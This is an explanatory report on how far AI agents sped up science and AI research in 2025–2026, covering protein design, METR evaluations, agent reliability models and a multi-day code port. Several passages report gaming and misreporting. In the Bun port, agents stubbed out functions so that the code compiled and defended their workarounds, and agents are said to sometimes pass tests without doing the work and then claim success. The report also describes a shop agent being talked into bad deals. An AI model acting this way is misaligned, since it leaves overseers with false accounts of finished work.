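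Other specialists could also have found ART. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. In February 2025 a team led by Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, reported another family of RNA-guided systems, which it found through a large search of natural diversity. The McGovern Institute (2025) says that scientists can reprogram that family to target any DNA sequence. Zhang called the ART repeats "genuinely intriguing", but nobody yet knows what ART does, so it is at a much earlier stage than his team's discovery was when it was published.

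### Proteins designed to order

The best-documented chemistry result from 2026 covered here is less dramatic. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes asking Claude to design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. The account is Anthropic's own, but two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they attached.

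Anthropic chose the targets and wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to design proteins, so a lot of human expertise went in at the start. After that, its scientists gave no advice. Claude decided where on each target the new protein should attach, ran publicly available design programs, tested the resulting designs in simulation and chose which ones to send to the laboratory.

Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Of its 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) attached, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%, according to Anthropic. On a target from a public competition run by Adaptyv Bio, 40% of the designs from one version of Claude attached, compared with 3.7% of the competitors' designs, and its top-ranked design beat the winner. Results varied widely between targets. All 90 designs for a smooth bacterial protein failed. On TNFα, an important drug target, the generally weaker of the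 two Claude models succeeded where the stronger one failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

Most of the targets were standard and already had published binders, though Claude had to check that its designs were original. Anthropic released the prompts and data, which makes the work easier to repeat. It also plans more measurements to confirm the results. Minibinders aren't a standard type of drug, and attaching to the target is only the first step towards a medicine.

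Still, this is good evidence that AI can match leading specialists at one well-defined part of drug research. That part also has unusually clear feedback, because a design either attaches or it doesn't, and folding programs can give a rough answer before anyone makes the protein.

### How much time faster thinking saves

Suppose that reading, planning and analysis take up 40% of a project's calendar time and experiments take up the other 60%. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes

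0.4 / 10 + 0.6 = 0.64

of its former time. That is a speed-up of 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. If the thinking took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

Laboratory work also limits how much AI can speed up protein design. Suppose a specialist needs four weeks to design a set of binders and the laboratory needs another four to make and test them. Claude's longest session took two days. If the design took that long, it would be 14 times faster, but the whole job would fall from 56 days to 30, or about 1.9 times faster.

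AI might also shorten the experimental part. If it halved the experimental time in the first example, the project would take 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.34 of its former time, and the speed-up would rise to about 2.9. AI might do this in several ways, some more convincing than others.

One way is to choose better experiments. Claude's designs succeeded about twice as often as usual, so a laboratory could get the same number of binders from half as many designs. This mostly saves money, because laboratories test designs side by side and 15 proteins take nearly as long as 30. It also saves time when a better first round makes a second unnecessary, which matters most for hard targets. On an ordinary target with a 12.5% success rate, 30 independent designs already have a 98% chance of including at least one binder.

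Simulation can replace some experiments if the simulator is accurate enough. It works fairly well for protein shapes, which is why Claude could discard so many designs before laboratory testing. It works much less well for patients. Gottweis and colleagues warn that even strong results in cells don't guarantee success in patients, because a drug may not reach the tumour or may damage something else on the way.

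Automated laboratories address the need for experiments more directly. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* (Singh, Lane and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines machine learning and language models with a biofoundry, a laboratory in which machines build and test biological samples. The system improves an enzyme without human help once it has a starting sequence and a way to measure the quality of each new version. Such machines can work overnight and start each round as soon as the last one ends. But someone still has to choose an enzyme worth improving and a number that measures the improvement, and no such number exists for much of biology.

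How much time automation can save also depends on why experiments take so long. Anthropic's chemistry test used data from a contract laboratory's routine check of a compound's identity and purity. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, although each of the two instruments needs about ten minutes or less and staff spent only about two minutes of hands-on work on each spectrum from the first instrument. Claude processed the raw files in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

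Most of those four days therefore went on waiting for somebody to do the next step. This is only one routine sample, but it suggests that part of the 60% is this kind of waiting, which faster software and automated equipment can shorten. They can do little about a cell that takes a day to divide or a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

### Ideas, judgement or experiments

None of these results from general AI systems yet meets the definition of a breakthrough. Ngo's prediction seems to have been right about experimental science at the end of 2025, and it probably still is, though the reasons have changed.

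A shortage of ideas no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Co-Scientist gave the leukaemia specialists six times as many candidates as they tested, and it reached the microbiologists' answer in two days. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job* describes agents that planned a research project for a human-led group, and one of the scientists involved called the plan "quite creative". But these ideas are modest, such as a new use for a known drug. No AI system has yet proposed anything in biology that changed how scientists think about a whole field.

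Judgement is the hardest to assess because people supplied so much of it. They chose every research question, and for Co-Scientist they also chose which hypotheses to test, so the three successes out of five reflect the specialists' judgement as well as the system's. The enzyme search is better evidence because Claude's agents chose their own leads, but one interesting system out of 20 is hard to judge without knowing how the other 19 turned out.

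Slow experiments are the clearest cause of the lag, since they limit progress however good the ideas are. They may not be the only cause, because nobody has shown that AI systems choose experiments as well as the best scientists do.

One laboratory could test whether AI is held back by weak ideas, poor judgement about which ideas to test, or slow experiments. AI and experts would each write a long list of hypotheses about the same disease. AI would choose 50 from each list and experts another 50 from each, and the staff testing these 200 hypotheses wouldn't know who had proposed or chosen them. If AI's ideas succeeded 30% of the time when experts chose them and 15% when AI did, the weakness would be in AI's judgement. If experts' ideas did better whoever chose them, the weakness would be in AI's ideas. If all four groups did equally well, slow experiments would be the most likely cause. The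 trial would also need some hypotheses picked at random, to show whether AI's or experts' choices beat chance.

Judgement is cheaper to study in a science whose experiments run entirely on computers. Machine learning is one such science, and AI companies have strong reasons to automate it.

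## Judgement in research, as measured in AI laboratories

A machine learning experiment runs entirely on computers. A researcher changes something about how a model learns, trains a small copy and compares its scores with those of an unchanged copy. The computers log every command and result. In 2026 researchers handed much of this work to AI agents, whose sessions are also logged. AI research therefore probably has a fuller record than any other science of which work was done by machines and which by people.

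AI companies have begun to publish figures from these logs, but they also sell the agents. Their figures could mislead in either direction, because a high success rate helps them advertise and an assurance that people remain in charge helps them politically.

Research judgement, the skill that matters most here, means choosing questions, designing informative tests and telling useful results from useless ones. Much of a researcher's day needs little of it. Epoch AI has divided AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the findings. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* applied this scheme to everything the company's research agents had written and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Most figures on agents at work therefore describe phases in which somebody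 else has already made the main choices.

### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

For the September post, OpenAI used real tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents. A separate AI agent classified each attempt as a success or a failure, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out attempts whose outcome was unclear. If, for example, 40 out of 100 attempts succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

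In those figures, a task could count as successful even if a person had helped. In the six months before the post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

A second report, also called *Research acceleration*, followed on 18 November and estimated how often agents finish tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method since the first report, as the writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, so the September and November figures don't form a single series.

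Some of the rise may have come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate to the agents. OpenAI warned of this possibility, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The company's rates for different kinds of work, including those for technical questions and building environments in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show how large this effect could be.

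| Kind of work | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

If a team gave its agents only the first and last kinds of work, the overall success rate would be about 36% when monitoring made up 20% of the tasks and 52% when it made up half, even though the agents were no better. The September post reported that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work over time, which would have the opposite effect and hide some of the agents' improvement.

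The table is a poor guide to judgement. Code for running finished models, which researchers call inference code, has the lowest rate, but its results are fairly easy to check, since the model should give the same answers faster or at lower cost. Agents probably fail at it for reasons other than poor judgement, such as the size of the existing software and the number of parts that have to work together. Environments are a better example of work that needs judgement, because somebody has to decide what a model should learn from them and write a scoring rule that the model can't exploit.

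The rates by phase are just as hard to interpret. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that from August to October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of building tasks. Analysis has a higher rate than building, even though it seems to need more judgement. However, analysis includes both plotting the results of six experiments and explaining why a model stopped improving, and only the second needs much judgement. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

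### Who has the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to a person, though AI had helped to implement the ideas. (Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.)

The answers changed for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the November report. Pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in post-training (which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining) and in safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

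These answers are a few people's memories of who thought of what, and an idea that comes up in a long conversation may have no clear owner. People may also credit themselves more readily than they credit a program. An idea has to pass months of testing before it reaches a released model, so the answers about GPT-6.2 Astra partly describe agents that were already out of date by November.

OpenAI's staff still think they are better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some said the agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people must check before using it in larger experiments. One pretraining researcher agreed that he judged ideas better than the agents did, but had no confidence that this would last.

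The same people value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 members of the research organisation, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months. In another poll, 27 out of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Both choices were hypothetical, so the exact numbers mean little. The poll also compares AI with a competent engineer, whereas the researchers' doubts are about whether AI can replace the researchers themselves.

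### Tests designed to measure judgement

A better test would give an AI system a task that depends mostly on judgement and have specialists assess the result. METR included such tasks in its November 2026 update on public models, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and researchers at METR, which specialises in such evaluations, scored the designs. A program can't easily grade this work, because an evaluation can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. For instance, a test of whether models can plan experiments might just give higher marks to longer plans, and the designer has to anticipate that.

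METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. But the Newsroom America piece also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

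Both findings could be true despite their apparent conflict, because a design may be competent enough to pass and still not be one that a specialist would want to use. In that case, models improved a lot in a year but remained well behind the people who do this best. The result would also count less against AI if good machine-learning engineers from outside METR often failed to satisfy the same raters.

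In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Philosophy is very different from training neural networks, but the task partly resembles reviewing research because the scorer has to find the weak step in an argument that reads well.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. Each score takes an expert's time, so there are few of them, and experts may disagree or raise their standards as models improve.

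These results agree with METR's earlier *June 2026 progress report* (2026), for which METR gave agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking its own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. The agents were significantly weaker where a challenge required strategic judgement or good predictions of what an opponent would do. On a separate benchmark, agents could already recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks.

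#### A contest with a precise score

METR also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 improvements. Anyone can check an entry by running it, so the main difficulty is deciding what to try. Two leading contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

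The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement in speed, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had six AI models try to improve a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. By METR's estimate, those gains would have cost about $2,500 and $3,750 if people had done the work.

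The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. He did admire one clever low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5. This verdict is more favourable than the one on the evaluation designs, as expected if a precise score makes up for some lack of judgement. An agent that can measure each change can use the score to discard its bad ideas. It still has to think of good ones, and the easy ones had been found long before the agents started.

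These models are older than Opus 5.5, so the small gains may no longer be typical. The cost estimate for human work is also very uncertain, as METR stresses. The maintainer's comments on originality are probably more useful, because they describe the kind of ideas the agents had, not just how much time they saved.

### Faster research with people still in charge

AI has sped up research despite its weak judgement. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 people and saw test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models. In a report published on 5 November, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi quotes METR's warning that the true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3.

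The main published evidence is Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but considered this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so if Anthropic didn't use AI in its research, it would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

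People directed most of this work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and only occasionally contributes fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

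Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That sounds incompatible with a company that is moving only twice as fast. But if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would take

0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.5

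of its former time, which is a speed-up of about two. The unchanged part might include choosing directions, waiting for large training runs and checking what agents have done. This only shows that the two numbers can fit together. The 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, the office chat service, and METR called them very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

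#### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but outsiders have to take METR's word for the most important part of the argument.

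The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the index, the part of METR's reasoning that readers can see. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast if the index is adjusted for that jump. Luisa Rodriguez, who discussed the report on a podcast for the organisation 80,000 Hours, relays a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He says the index wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part that Anthropic left in. He may be right, but readers can't test METR's main reason without seeing it.

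According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute as the explanation, and the economists left open how much of the gain came from AI. The acceleration also looks smaller in comparisons with other companies' models, so part of it may have been Anthropic catching up.

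Anthropic's index also covers mostly tasks that are easy to check, so it is a good measure of whether Anthropic is producing better coders but a bad one of whether it is producing better judges of research. A speed-up of 1.4 under human direction would still be large for a whole company, and nearly all the critics accept that AI contributed to some extent.

#### Many cheap attempts instead of a good choice

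One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each idea independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An expert who can test only one idea is less likely to succeed, even if they pick well enough to have a 30% chance.

This works only while tests take few resources. A company can run thousands of small experiments but only a few of its largest training runs, so it has to choose what to try in those. Results from small models don't always hold for large ones, so a researcher with ten successful small experiments may still find it hard to decide which to use.

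People also have little time to check the results. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only supervising would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. OpenAI predicted in September that the work hardest to automate would take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Its staff already seem to spend more of their time deciding what agents should do and whether to trust their results.

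### Whether better feedback could close the gap

METR's ratings of evaluation designs are the clearest sign that AI is closing the gap in research judgement, since they compare models a year apart on the same kind of task. The credit some OpenAI researchers gave Codex is another sign. But there is much less evidence for this than for AI becoming faster at coding and mathematics.

That pattern fits the earlier argument that AI learns fastest where feedback is easy to get. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on this set-up, but it also had too little early data to rule out an acceleration.

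Developers could try to create a better training signal for judgement. An AI company has logs of a huge number of past experiments, including failed ones. It could show a model descriptions of two experiments, ask which worked better, and reward a correct answer. A program could then score at least one part of judgement, the ability to predict results.

This idea has two problems. The logs contain only experiments that somebody thought worth running, so the model would learn little about ideas that nobody considered. It would also learn mostly from small experiments, because a company that makes ten major research bets a year gets only ten results from them, some of which take longer than a year to become clear.

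Ten results are far too few even to measure judgement. A standard statistical test needs about 200 decisions to distinguish somebody who picks the better of two options 60% of the time from somebody who tosses a coin, which would take 20 years at ten decisions a year. This limit applies to people as well as AI, so nobody knows how good the best researchers' judgement is. OpenAI's staff may be right that they choose better than their agents, but the evidence is mostly their own opinion.

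A trial like the one suggested earlier for biology would be quick for smaller decisions. If a company's best researchers and its best model each chose 100 of 400 proposed experiments, and each experiment took about 15 minutes of computing, the trial would take at most 50 hours on one machine. Even if the model won, people might still be better at the largest decisions, which depend on what will work at a scale nobody has tried.

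Developers might not need a special signal to train judgement if it improves along with everything else. Models became better at designing evaluations in a year when most measured progress was in code and mathematics, which suggests that some skill carried over. But Anthropic may also have trained its models on experts' opinions of research, and a model trained that way could learn to please those experts without getting better at picking experiments that work.

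## Carrying out a plan over several days

Ngo expected AI to lead at writing plans by the end of 2025, but he expected the best humans to stay ahead at carrying them out over several days. He explained in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that writing a plan "doesn't get you very far", because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and adjust.

Suppose a company wants to move its office in five days. A model can write a sensible plan in a minute for booking the movers, reserving the lift, transferring the internet connection and giving suppliers the new address. On Tuesday the internet provider says it needs ten working days. Somebody then has to work out which other arrangements depend on the connection, change them, and remember on Friday what they promised the movers on Monday. A longer plan wouldn't have helped much, since nobody can list every surprise in advance.

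Ngo thought this kind of coherence was hard even for people, although evolution had presumably selected strongly for it. His claim about writing plans is difficult to check, because a company that follows one plan can't find out how another would have turned out. There is much more evidence about carrying out plans.

### How mistakes add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a plan has 100 steps, the chance that it makes no mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 500 steps, the chance is below 1%.

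Now suppose the agent catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave a lasting mistake, and the chance of finishing the 100 steps without one rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. In general,

chance of success = (1 − *e* × (1 − *r*))^*n*

where *e* is the share of steps that go wrong, *r* is the share of mistakes that the agent repairs and *n* is the number of steps. Repairing nine mistakes in ten helps exactly as much as making a tenth as many, so the ability to notice a mistake matters as much as the error rate.

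A worker who makes more mistakes can still be more likely to complete a long plan if they repair a larger share of them. Over 100 steps, a person who gets 3% of steps wrong but repairs 95% of those mistakes will succeed 86% of the time, while an agent that gets only 1% wrong but repairs half will succeed 61% of the time.

The formula oversimplifies by treating every unrepaired mistake as fatal and every repair as effortless. A wrong delivery date takes a minute to correct on Monday, but by Friday the correction may undo four days of work. Some mistakes are also harder to notice than others. A wrong number in a spreadsheet looks just like a right one, whereas a program crash is obvious.

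### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's tests of AI on software and research tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Ord noticed that success fell with task length roughly as if each model had a fixed chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This pattern is called a constant hazard rate, and radioactive decay follows it too.

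On this model, the 50% horizon is a half-life. If it is *T* hours, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

2^(−*t*/*T*)

An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. So an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by continuing.

The model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks when a user needs higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as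 a sign that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model from 2026, fits a constant hazard rate less well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the model's horizon at about 3.1 hours for 80% success and at least 16 hours for 50%, a ratio of 0.19 or less. At a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would be at least 5.2 hours.

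If the figures are right, Mythos fails more often on short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and less often on long ones. Ord had already abandoned the constant rate by then. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one number, *k*, to the formula:

2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the original model. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With a *k* of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 20 hours, which is consistent with METR's "at least 16".

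The difference in *k* matters most for long tasks. The table shows the chance of success for three workers who each have a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical AI model (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 30% | 38% |

A person and an AI model can have the same 50% horizon, and the person will still be more dependable over a working week. This might be because people are better at catching their own mistakes. In METR's data, people completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord wrote that a constant hazard rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but his own formula gives 0.4%, so the contrast is larger than he suggested.

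He also gave a less interesting explanation, which is that the human data combine people of different ability. Weaker people fail early and stronger people complete most of the long tasks, so the average success rate falls slowly even if each person has a constant hazard rate. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can have the same effect on an AI model's results, so a *k* below 1 doesn't prove that an agent becomes more dependable as it works.

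The Mythos comparison is also rough because 16 hours is a lower bound, at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Estimates are far more uncertain at high reliability. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is 14 minutes with a constant hazard rate and about 50 seconds with a *k* of 0.6. Ord notes that the curve METR uses gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as Hamilton's does, and that the data are insufficient to tell which is right. Nobody can yet say how long a job can be if an agent is to fail at it only once in 100 times.

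### How agents keep working for days

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Several days of work produce far more text than fits, so the harness has to select which text to give the model at each step.

One solution is compaction. When the context window is nearly full, the model summarises its work so far, and the harness replaces the old text with the summary. Memory can matter a lot on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts agents in unfamiliar games without telling them the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that removed its reasoning after every move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.9% with a harness that kept the reasoning and compacted long conversations. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the model was the same in both runs.

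The second harness added both features at once, so the result doesn't show how much compaction contributed. The games also have fixed rules, so a correct note stays correct, whereas in an office the client may change the deadline after the agent has written it down.

Compaction can also lose instructions. If a manager tells the agent in the first message not to contact customers and the summary leaves this out, the agent no longer has the rule. Goals can shift too, because the model writes each summary partly from the last one. After several rounds of compaction, "find out why sales fell" might become "fix the fall in sales".

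Files are a more permanent form of memory. An agent can save its instructions, decisions and list of unfinished work, then reread them later. This works only if the agent looks at the right file and the file is still accurate. When many agents share a file, one mistake in it can spread to all of them.

An agent can also divide the work among sub-agents. Each sub-agent starts with an empty context window and a small job, so it has less to keep in context. But it has only the information the main agent gives it. Two sub-agents may make incompatible choices or overwrite each other's work, and the main agent may accept a report that a job is finished when it isn't.

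Automatic tests catch some of these mistakes. After each change, a program checks the result and gives the agent a list of failures to fix. In the formula above, tests raise *r*, the share of mistakes that the agent repairs. But an agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the work, then report success.

### Porting half a million lines of code

The best-documented example of multi-day work with these methods is a software project from May 2026. Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been causing crashes in Bun. (A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run.)

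In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at a time. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model. The account therefore comes from the company itself, though some of it is easy to check. Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found convincing evidence that it ran on the Rust version of Bun.

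The project went through five stages:

1. Sumner talked to Claude for about three hours about how to express Zig code in Rust. Claude saved the decisions in a guide for the other agents, and a second file recorded how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory.
2. The agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. For every file, one agent wrote the new code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth made the corrections.
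3. None of the new code worked at first. The compiler produced about 16,000 error messages, which the harness divided among the agents.
4. The agents got Bun's basic commands working, so that they could start running its tests.
5. They fixed the code until it passed every test on six types of computer.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Much of the remaining time went into the tests. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did.

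The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. If two reviewers each independently caught 70% of mistakes, together they would catch 91%, close to the nine in ten in the earlier example. These reviewers weren't fully independent, because they were copies of the same model, but they found serious mistakes that the compiler had accepted.

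The work went wrong several times, and Sumner had to correct it:

- A few minutes into the main translation, agents began to undo one another's changes. One temporarily put away all unsaved work, and another deleted it. Sumner banned the commands they had used and split the agents among four separate copies of the code.
- When he asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. The compiler accepted these, but the functions did nothing. Agents also wrote long comments defending their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject code that needed such a comment.
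- Some tests used so much memory and disk space that the computer crashed. Asking the agents to be careful wasn't enough, and Sumner had to limit what each test could use.

He spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems and changing the agents' instructions. So the project is strong evidence that agents can do an enormous amount of work under a plan, but weaker evidence that they can keep that work on track themselves. He was the one who noticed that "make it compile" had turned into "make the errors disappear", which is the kind of skill Ngo expected people to keep.

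Bun was also unusually well suited to AI. The old program defined what the new one should do, and its tests made about 1.39 million separate checks on one version of Linux. Even so, Sumner knows of 19 things that worked before the translation and broke afterwards, all since fixed. In one case, an agent put in a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048 and left a note to replace it later, but no agent did. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects but enough for the tests.

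The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, which would cost roughly $900,000 at $150 an hour. Even if his estimate is far off, the agents were much faster and probably cheaper. Ngo had expected people to be better but slower than AI at long plans, and he was clearly right about the speed.

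### Work without an answer key

Running a business is a harder test of persistence, because no test suite can show whether a given day's decision was right. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a vending machine for months of simulated time. The model ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a small daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, started with $500 and finished with an average of about $2,200. The one person who tried the game finished with $844.

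But the results varied enormously between runs, and every model had some that went badly wrong. Often the agent misread a delivery date, tried to sell stock that hadn't arrived, and never recovered. One agent decided its business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory space wasn't the whole problem.

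Anthropic tried something similar with real goods in Project Vend. For about a month in 2025, Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff with a staff discount, Claude announced a plan to end the discounts but was offering them again within days.

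In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly made a profit. Staff could still talk the agents into bad deals. Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments, so the results are better evidence about the situation at Ngo's deadline than about the best agents a year later.

Agents also did poorly in October 2025, close to the deadline, when researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave them real freelance projects in areas such as game development and data analysis. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept, according to Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, blamed part of the failure on agents' lack of long-term memory and inability to learn from experience.

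AA-Briefcase, a later test from the company Artificial Analysis, covers office projects that would last several weeks. The agent has to find what matters in thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones did the obvious parts well but missed details that required combining several sources.

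Claude Fable 5 did most of the work on a successful 11-day software project but almost never fully completed an office project. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Sumner supervised the software work and spent thousands of times as much on computing. Meeting every requirement is also a harsh standard that many professionals would sometimes miss. But the difference is about what one would expect if agents rely heavily on tests to notice their mistakes, since an office agent that overlooks a message gets no error report.

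### Attempting the same task three times

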